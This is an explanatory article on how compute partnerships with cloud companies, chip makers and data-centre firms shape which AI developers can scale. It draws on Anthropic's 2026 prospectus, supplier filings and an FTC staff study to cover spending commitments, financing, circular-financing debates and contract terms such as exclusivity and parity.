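# Compute partnerships and their influence on which AI developers can scale

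## Why AI developers depend on compute suppliers

Compute is the specialised chips, data centres and electric power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the service of renting them out. The developers of some of the largest models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), own little compute and buy most of what they use from a small group of suppliers: cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom, and a newer set of data-centre firms. Several of these suppliers also own shares in the developers, guarantee their debts, sell or use their models, and train competing models of their own. A compute partnership is a long-term supply deal that comes with a second tie of this kind.

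### What a large model consumes

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data. Using the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both require vast numbers of matrix multiplications, so they need chips that can do many of them at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading designer. Google has its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, reports that such chips are several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors, so ordinary processors are no substitute.

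Training a frontier model requires thousands of these chips to work together, effectively as one machine, for weeks or months. The developer needs all of them at once and without interruption, so it reserves capacity instead of renting by the hour. Inference is spread out over the day and grows with the number of customers, so a developer with a popular product needs more chips every month to keep up with requests.

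According to PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, Anthropic rents more than 220,000 GPUs, with more than 300 megawatts of power, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also competes directly with Anthropic in AI models. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about what a small electric heater draws. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

Newer blocks of compute are measured in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's building programme, traces $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems and another $15.2 billion for data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. That is up to $34 billion a gigawatt for the TPU systems and about $11 billion a gigawatt for the data centres. The debt may not cover the full price, but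 these figures indicate that most of the money goes on chips.

In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion, or 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue, according to the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The company's operating profit for the quarter was $974 million, so its operating costs totaled about $10.6 billion, and compute made up a little over half of them. Carpinelli and colleagues name only one other cost of comparable size for AI developers, the pay of scarce researchers.

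The second quarter of 2026 was a good one for Anthropic. The half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) imply that compute took about 70 cents of each dollar in the first quarter. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025, when it took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

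### Why developers book years ahead

A developer cannot get a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at short notice. A usable site needs a large, completed grid connection, permits, equipment and a builder with available crews, and Epoch AI points out that an empty parcel of land is no substitute. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack, a company that rents and operates data-centre space, therefore took capacity at five sites from several operators so that construction could proceed in parallel. The wait is still long. Anthropic (2026) announced a deal in April with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, the first of which is due in 2027. Other capacity that Anthropic has already signed for starts between 2028 and 2031.

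Developers also depend on suppliers because of how data centres are financed. Many are not built until a customer signs a lease, because lenders fund construction on the strength of the rent the tenant has promised to pay, with the building as collateral. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the operator TeraWulf builds the data centre and Fluidstack has a ten-year lease. Fluidstack begins paying rent as each building is finished, and the rent repays the lenders. A developer that waits to see how much compute it will need may find that nobody has built it.

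A developer that outgrows its booked compute may find more, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic grew faster than its bookings and bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. Its amended prospectus, reviewed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), describes such compute as costing "significantly more" than the same compute under multi-year commitments. Anthropic ended the quarter with an operating loss of $567 million. Compute was only part of the cause, since the company would have made a profit without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Still, the higher price of short-term compute is a strong reason to commit early.

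A developer that commits to compute early takes on the risk that demand will fall short. Long contracts usually carry a minimum commitment, an amount the buyer must pay over the contract's life whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion by the start of November 2026, far more than its own customers had committed to spend. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses paying for what they used, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is betting that demand will arrive on schedule, which gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the suppliers it owes.

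### The layers, and who sits in several of them

Compute reaches a developer through a chain of companies, each doing a different job.

| Layer | What the company does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the processors | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| Chip manufacturer | Runs the plants that make them | TSMC, Samsung |
| Data-centre operator | Secures land and power, then builds and runs the site | TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 |
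| Cloud company | Rents out computing capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; CoreWeave and Lambda, which mainly rent out AI chips and go by the name of neoclouds |
| Developer | Trains models and sells their use | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

Few companies compete in most of these layers. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies with high profit margins and high barriers to entry, especially in manufacturing, where a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and requires know-how that rivals struggle to copy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world cloud market, but that figure includes ordinary web hosting and databases, so it only roughly indicates who controls the chips that matter for training.

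Economists call the relationship between a supplier and its customer vertical because the two work at different stages of production, with the supplier upstream and the customer downstream. In AI the distinction is less clear because so many firms work at more than one stage. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built a database of links among thousands of organisations, starting from 36 major model providers. At least eight of those providers also sell chips or cloud capacity: Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.

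Some compute suppliers also compete with and invest in the AI developers they supply, and Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom's help and runs one of the three big clouds. It trains the Gemini models, which compete with Claude. It also owns part of Anthropic, guarantees some of the rent on data centres built for Anthropic, and pays to use Claude. Amazon has a cloud, its own AI chip (Trainium), its own models and a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft rents out compute, develops models and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

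A developer's supplier is often also a rival that trains its own models on the same scarce chips. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about Anthropic's business and compute requirements to shape their own competitive plans. A chip maker or neocloud with no large model business of its own has less reason to do either.

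Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on compute suppliers. It runs its work on four families of chips (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's) and spent years developing software that sends each job to whichever suits it, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one supplier. In autumn 2026 it also began signing leases for a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it rents data centres and chips through its own partners instead of buying a cloud company's finished service. But it still depends on the same few firms. The largest potential sources of financing for its infrastructure in 2026 are Broadcom, Google and Amazon, in that order.

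### What each side gets when a supplier invests

A young AI developer has to commit tens of billions of dollars to compute before it has earned the money. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Anthropic sold shares to ordinary investors, but compute suppliers are unusually willing backers because they profit from a developer's spending on compute as well as from its shares.

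In the simplest arrangement, compute-for-equity, a supplier buys a stake in the developer, and the developer commits to spending much of the money on that supplier's compute. That money then returns to the supplier as sales. Staff at the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), studied three partnerships of this general type, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. The developers got cash and large amounts of discounted compute. The cloud companies got equity, rights to a share of revenue, billions of dollars of committed cloud spending and, in some cases, a say in the developer's decisions.

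Cloud companies also got information from their partnerships with AI developers, which may be valuable. One described what it learned from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball" on future demand for AI infrastructure. Another wrote in an internal document that it could learn to refine AI models faster by working with a partner than by waiting for its own models to mature. Microsoft's deal also let it build OpenAI's models into its own products.

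Critics worry that these loops inflate apparent demand because the same dollars are counted first as investment and then as revenue. Cen and colleagues write that some circular ties may reflect a healthy industry, while others may signal concentration or an effort to inflate market value. The difference depends on whether the developer has paying customers for what it does with the compute, and by 2026 Anthropic clearly had them.

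A supplier can also lend its good name and keep its cash. The $34.5 billion TPU financing worked like this:

1. Investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs agreed to lend the money to a company created for the deal.
2. That company buys the TPU racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

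Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into service, provides none of the $30 billion upfront, but its guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing. Lenders asked for 5.75% on the largest portion of the debt that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-percentage-point gap as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, since the lower-rate debt is also repaid first.

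A supplier can hold a very valuable stake in an AI developer without ordinary voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Contracts may still give a supplier influence that its shares do not.

Compute suppliers became major investors in AI developers over about seven years. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by 2023. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion, and by 2025 it had bought $8 billion of Anthropic's notes. Google also invested in Anthropic in this period, on a smaller scale. Chip makers followed. In November 2025 Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic and Microsoft committed up to $5 billion, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*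 (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Two questions about the suppliers' position

Epoch AI's evidence partly weighs against the idea that compute partnerships decide which developers can scale, that is, train and serve ever larger models. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, because lenders will pay for chips and buildings on the basis of a developer's promise of future payments. But Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in Epoch AI's main example, and a developer without such a backer might have raised much less or paid more.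 One company told FTC staff that only a few players could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to stay ahead. Whether partnerships decide who can scale depends mainly on whether a capable developer without a partner could get similar chips, on similar terms, at about the same time.

Suppliers can hold up a training run by refusing capacity, so they could in principle enforce rules on developers, particularly safety rules. But a supplier would often have a financial reason not to refuse, because the developer is one of its largest customers, it owns shares in the developer, and it may have promised to cover the developer's debts.

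## Adding up what the parties have promised

Over about two weeks in autumn 2026, reporters and analysts who had read Anthropic's prospectus put its future compute spending at $475 billion, $567 billion, $750 billion and $900.9 billion. All four figures have some basis in the document. The figures differ because some writers counted leases and others didn't, some included money that Anthropic may never have to pay, and Anthropic kept signing deals while it revised the filing. How much power a supplier has over a developer, and how much the supplier would lose by using that power, both depend on totals like these.

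### How to make the figures comparable

Companies that announce a compute partnership tend to fold several promises into one number. These steps separate them.

1. Give each tie its own line: the supply contract, any share purchase, any loan or guarantee, and any deal under which the supplier resells the developer's models.
2. Mark how firm each amount is. A minimum commitment is firm. A figure with "up to" in front of it is a ceiling, and the real amount may be far lower. A letter of intent, in which two companies declare that they mean to make a deal, usually binds neither of them to go through with it, so it counts as zero.
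3. Note who can cancel, from what date and on how much notice. The supplier's right to leave matters as much as the developer's.
4. Divide the amount by the number of years it covers.
5. Remove money that appears twice. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Anthropic pays for capacity that Fluidstack rents from TeraWulf, so the same dollars can turn up in several companies' accounts. Count only what the developer itself pays.
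6. Look up the other party's account of the same deal.

An announced figure can be too low as well as too high. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Associated Press' *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026), but the minimum in the prospectus is $110.0 billion. The Microsoft deal was announced at $30 billion in November 2025 and had a minimum of $44.9 billion a year later.

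### What Anthropic owes for compute

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums from the amended filing of 2 November 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the cancellation terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
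| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic, for an unfixed breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Either company, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
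| Google and others, for extra TPUs | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery, price and deployment conditions |

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. The Google and Amazon contracts include a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, subject to some adjustments.

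The cloud providers still have to deliver the capacity to earn the money, and Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule.

Figures like these also need a date because they can change within a week. Rijo reported that Anthropic put the Google minimum at $114.5 billion on 26 October and at $121.3 billion a week later.

The SpaceX contract is nominally about as large as Google's, but it is a much weaker commitment. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. That is more than the combined yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft (about $34 billion by Sean's arithmetic). But if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would end by about the end of June 2027, and it would have paid at most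 about $22 billion from December onwards.

SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so a competitor in AI models can give three months' notice and end what may be Anthropic's largest compute contract by yearly spending.

Kahn's total of "at least $389.9 billion" for Anthropic's pledges to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft wrongly adds a maximum to minimums. It combines Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three cloud providers as of 26 October, which came to $269.4 billion, with the $120.5 billion ceiling on the SpaceX deal. Anthropic must pay SpaceX only a small part of that ceiling whatever happens.

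Anthropic has also signed with smaller suppliers. *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* (Smalera, 2026) lists reported deals of $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, a British neocloud. Each year, the Nscale contract is worth about 23 times the company's revenue.

### What the $900.9 billion contains

Anthropic raised its total for purchase and lease obligations to $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. About half of that, an estimated $451.2 billion, is future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by 30 September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of those leases can be terminated, and some depend on the landlord getting permits or finance. AIStockWire's own total for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, because it counts signed compute contracts at face value, including "up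 to" ceilings, and counts data-centre leases separately. It classes $441.7 billion of that total as non-cancellable.

Forlini adds $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027 to the estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPUs, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations, so the $900.9 billion isn't an upper limit on what it might spend.

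The timing of these payments matters more than the total. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. (The similarity to the $451.2 billion lease figure seems to be a coincidence.) Anthropic can cover the first year, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September, before its share sale in November.

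After that, Anthropic needs its revenue to grow. Its payments up to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so it would have to rise by more than half to cover these payments alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

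### Money that moves from supplier to developer

Google, Amazon and Broadcom also finance Anthropic. Headline figures for this financing combine cash already paid, cash that may come later and the current value of old purchases.

Amazon is the clearest example. By 30 June 2026 it had paid in $8 billion for convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion for non-voting shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Another $15 billion was available if Anthropic met milestones. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Measured by that value, Amazon is more a shareholder in Anthropic than a supplier, even though the $18 billion it paid in is much less than the $110 billion supply contract.

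Even the parties to a single loan can disagree about its value. Anthropic valued Amazon's notes at $130.5 billion, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion on the same date.

In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, subject to conditions. It also got an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public. Using the option reduces the remaining financing by up to the same amount, so it should not be added to the $20 billion.

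*Anthropic IPO Preview* can lead to a similar error. It lists the money that Nvidia and Microsoft promised in November 2025 separately from the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026. The $30 billion included "a portion" of the promised money, so a reader who sums the column counts that portion twice.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom. Anthropic can use the notes only to cover the quarterly fees it owes Broadcom for leased equipment, so Broadcom lends without handing over any cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a breach, and is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a dollar of deferred fees grows to about $1.56 over five years if unpaid. Adding the $42 billion to Anthropic's lease payments would count the same fees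 twice.

Cloud providers also resell Anthropic's products. Their marketplaces, where business customers buy software through their existing cloud accounts, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Because of these sales, the cloud providers owe Anthropic money too. Amazon may choose to withhold payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements to recover the $6.2 billion that Anthropic still owes on Amazon's older interest-free notes.

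### OpenAI, seen through its suppliers

OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders have to rely on its suppliers' disclosures. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI compute contracts. About $300 billion is with Oracle, and $250 billion is for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI agreed to when it restructured in October 2025. About $138 billion is with Amazon, based on subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the $248 billion Amazon has from the two developers combined. The remaining $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras, and OpenAI can cancel part of it.

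AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for OpenAI's $688 billion in commitments with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI is as tightly bound as Anthropic or could exit easily. A ranking of the two developers by total commitments compares them even though only Anthropic's terms are known.

The Oracle deal covers five years, according to Scott (2026), so it averages $60 billion a year, more than five times the minimum Anthropic has promised Amazon each year. The Financial Times reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, according to an earlier *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's revenue, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not.

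Oracle has to build the sites before OpenAI pays for them. After raising $20 billion in November 2026, Oracle said it had all the money it needed for the contract, including "vendor financing", which is credit from the companies that sell it equipment (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle's promise to supply OpenAI therefore depends partly on loans from its suppliers.

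OpenAI's share sales also include conditional commitments. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate. But The Republic reported that Amazon would pay only $15 billion at first, and the other $35 billion only if preset conditions were met. RTÉ's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in record funding round* gives Amazon's investment as "up to" $50 billion. About a third of the $110 billion was therefore conditional when it was announced. The round also came with supply deals. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* mentions a much larger contract with Amazon's cloud and commitments for Nvidia's newest chips.

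AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has a deal that works the other way round, with the supplier giving shares to the customer. AMD announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

OpenAI earns the warrants in stages, as it takes more chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the whole package would be worth $96 billion. The warrants therefore act as a very large rebate on the chips, and AMD's other shareholders pay for it through dilution of their stakes.

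The companies stated the size of the deal in gigawatts, not dollars, and AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total for OpenAI does not include it. The Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts alone add up to that amount.

OpenAI's plan to have Broadcom make chips for it also depended on a condition that a headline total would not show. According to The Information, Broadcom would not finance production until Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips.

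### Promises that shrank, and deals with one witness

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Many reports treated this as a $100 billion investment, although Nvidia warned its investors that November that the two companies might never reach a final agreement.

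By February 2026 Nvidia's September plan was "on ice" (O'Brien, *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion Investment from Amazon, Nvidia, and SoftBank*), and Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's round instead. The correct total includes only the $30 billion, since counting both would overstate Nvidia's stake more than fourfold.

The Information's report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google, over five years according to Zinner, is harder to settle. The prospectus, which came out later, gives a minimum of $121.3 billion over a little more than seven years, plus a separate estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs from Google and other suppliers. Neither figure matches $200 billion, nor does their sum. Zinner declines to call the earlier report wrong, since it and the prospectus may cover different agreements. That seems right, and the sensible course is to use the filing's minimum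 and leave out the $200 billion.

Some deals appear in only one party's documents. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found 18 ties, counting an investment and a cloud contract with the same company as two. Each side named the other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic alone disclosed eight, the partner alone disclosed four, and in two, neither side named the other.

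In some cases, only the partner has disclosed the tie. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, an internet-infrastructure company, but doesn't mention Akamai in the prospectus.

This is mostly because companies have to disclose what is material to them, meaning large enough to matter to their investors. Each year, the Akamai contract is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue, while Google's is worth about 4% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which refers to Anthropic only as "a private company". So a developer's deals often appear in the filings of its smallest suppliers. Amazon is an exception, since it names Anthropic even though the supply contract comes to only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

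### The charge of circular financing

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's processors, and the processors cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit, and owns $10 billion of shares that cost it $3 billion. If the shares keep their value, the chip maker is $7 billion better off. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses the $3 billion it spent making the processors, and for years it will have reported sales to its investors that were funded with its own money.

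The loop can also pass through a third company. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's newest racks for the campus it is building for OpenAI.

Circular deals also expose a supplier to two losses at once. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a $110 billion customer and a holding it values at $238.7 billion. Something similar happened around 2000, after Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their equipment. When the customers went bankrupt, the makers lost both the loans and the sales.

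Defenders reply that this is ordinary supplier credit. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and those sales count as real because the buyers repay the loans out of their wages.

Anthropic, too, earns enough from its customers to pay for its compute. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute cost $9.9 billion and its revenue was $17.0 billion. Money from Amazon and Google would cover less than a third of Anthropic's minimum commitment to each, and customers have to provide the rest. If Anthropic spent everything Amazon has invested or might still invest on Amazon's cloud, that would be $33 billion, or 30% of its minimum with Amazon. The $30 billion in Google's March agreement is about 25% of its minimum with Google.

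The defence has some gaps. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use and products, so part of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own compute partners. Marketplace sales are different because outside businesses pay for them. The Broadcom notes are circular by design, because Anthropic can use them only to pay Broadcom.

The charge is stronger against OpenAI. In 2025 it spent about 2.6 times its revenue, and investors and lenders made up the difference. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell to OpenAI, account for $80 billion of the $110 billion in the February round. OpenAI's revenue has grown several times since then, but a year of revenue at the pace reported in October 2026 would still not cover an average year of the Oracle contract. OpenAI also owes money to Microsoft and Amazon.

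## Reading the terms that give a supplier influence

A supplier's influence over a developer depends on the terms of their contract. A developer that owes its supplier $100 billion can have more independence than one that owes far less but may have to consult its supplier before every big decision. Companies usually keep these terms secret, so outsiders know about them mainly from the FTC's staff study of three partnerships, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus in October 2026.

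### How the FTC got to see the contracts

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order a company to answer written questions about its business, even when it has no enforcement case in mind. In January 2024 the FTC voted 3–0 to send such orders to Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, their practical effects on matters such as product releases and oversight, and the companies' own analyses of competition. Staff picked the three largest such partnerships reported in the press. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google had put in $2.55 billion.

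Staff saw documents that nobody outside the companies had seen, but had to protect trade secrets in what they published. Many findings therefore refer to "at least one partnership", and readers often can't tell which. Staff also took no view on whether anyone had broken the law, and warned that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

The information from the companies ends in September 2024, and the investments have grown a lot since then. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion by the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

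### Shares without votes, and caps on shares

A non-voting share gives its holder the same claim on a company's value as an ordinary share, but no say in electing directors or approving decisions. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), these shares carry no vote unless the law requires one, and they generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The buyer would then have voting rights that Amazon or Google lacked.

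In the FTC's sample, too, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, while Microsoft had not disclosed what kind of ownership it had in OpenAI. Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Internal documents showed that some of the companies thought it possible that the cloud partner would buy the developer outright, though others were less keen.

An ownership cap limits how much of the developer a supplier may hold. Amazon's cap on its stake in Anthropic is 12%, and Google's is 14.99%. Money that would take either company past its cap stays in Anthropic as an interest-free loan. For Google, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes a "rollover note" that replaces any shares above the cap.

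The caps protect Anthropic less than they seem to because, as Zinner points out, each investor can waive its own. Amazon chose not to waive its cap when Anthropic went public. If it had waived the cap and converted all its notes, it would have owned 23.6% of the company.

Amazon's 14.6% stake appears to contradict the 12% figure, possibly because the contract counts shares differently. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of about 13 billion, but a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon holds about 10.7% of the larger total.

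### Consultation and board rights

Consultation rights require a developer to listen to its supplier, or at least notify it, before making important decisions. FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives the chance to advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff also found a right to give input on a subject that the FTC redacted.

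Advice and notice rights are much weaker than a veto, and staff noted that the companies used them to differing degrees. Early notice is still useful to a supplier that also competes with the developer, because hearing of a new funding round or a rival supply deal before anyone else gives it time to make a counter-offer.

A board seat gives a supplier more influence than an observer's seat, because directors approve budgets and major corporate changes, while observers normally attend meetings without voting. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024, when it gave up the seat amid scrutiny from competition authorities. This limited the loss of access, since OpenAI would still keep Microsoft informed through regular stakeholder meetings, according to a company spokesperson. Earlier, the investor Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

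### Exclusivity and parity

Exclusivity prevents a developer from buying from, or selling through, anyone but its partner. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider and reaffirmed this in 2023, though it has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Exclusivity can also favour the developer. Microsoft built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use, and in 2020 described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers.

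Parity terms get less attention but may matter as much. They require the developer to treat its partner's cloud as well as it treats other clouds or its own customers. One cloud company said it had asked for new models as soon as the developer released them itself (its "core ask"), the same features and prices, equal marketing, and equal pay for the developer's sales staff wherever they made a sale.

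In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold directly. It couldn't launch a new model on its own service first, or keep a much better model for itself to draw customers away from the cloud. This requirement removes one of the few advantages a developer has over a cloud company with far more customers. It doesn't stop the developer from selling through other clouds, although staff found that multiple partnerships also restricted how far the developer could share the partnership's benefits with its partner's competitors.

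### Required spending and the supplier's own chips

All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large portion of the cloud company's investment on that company's cloud. Internal documents appear to contradict one cloud company's public claim that separate teams negotiated its investments and its cloud contracts. The first strategic reason one company listed for its partnership was the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

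Another document may be better evidence of bargaining power. In it, a cloud company noted that it took little risk by building data centres for its partner, because if the partner defaulted, the company could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. A supplier in that position can negotiate firmly, at least while chips are scarce. The developer has no similar fallback if it loses a training cluster halfway through a run.

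Discounts also make a developer reluctant to leave. Cloud companies gave their partners some discounts that were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. Google advertised about 56% off some AI hardware for a three-year commitment. Staff could not say whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices, so the difference is weaker evidence of favouritism than it first appears.

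Required spending ties a developer more closely to a supplier when it covers chips that the supplier designs. In January 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not sell their AI chips, so developers could only rent them through each company's cloud. Software written for one family of chips may not run on another. Nvidia's CUDA platform, for example, works only with Nvidia chips. A developer that has tuned its training software to Amazon's chips would have to redo much of that work to switch to another company's chips.

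In April 2026, Anthropic said that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Its ten-year commitment to Amazon covers Trainium2 to Trainium4, along with Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Anthropic also has an option to buy later generations, which it can decline if Trainium falls behind, although it would still owe Amazon the minimum. Google's TPUs are now less tied to Google, since Anthropic can lease them from a financing company that buys whole racks.

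The FTC also found plans for cloud companies and developers to design chips together around the developer's models. A developer gets chips that suit its models and some say in what its supplier builds next. But as the chips fit its models better, other suppliers' chips become less attractive by comparison.

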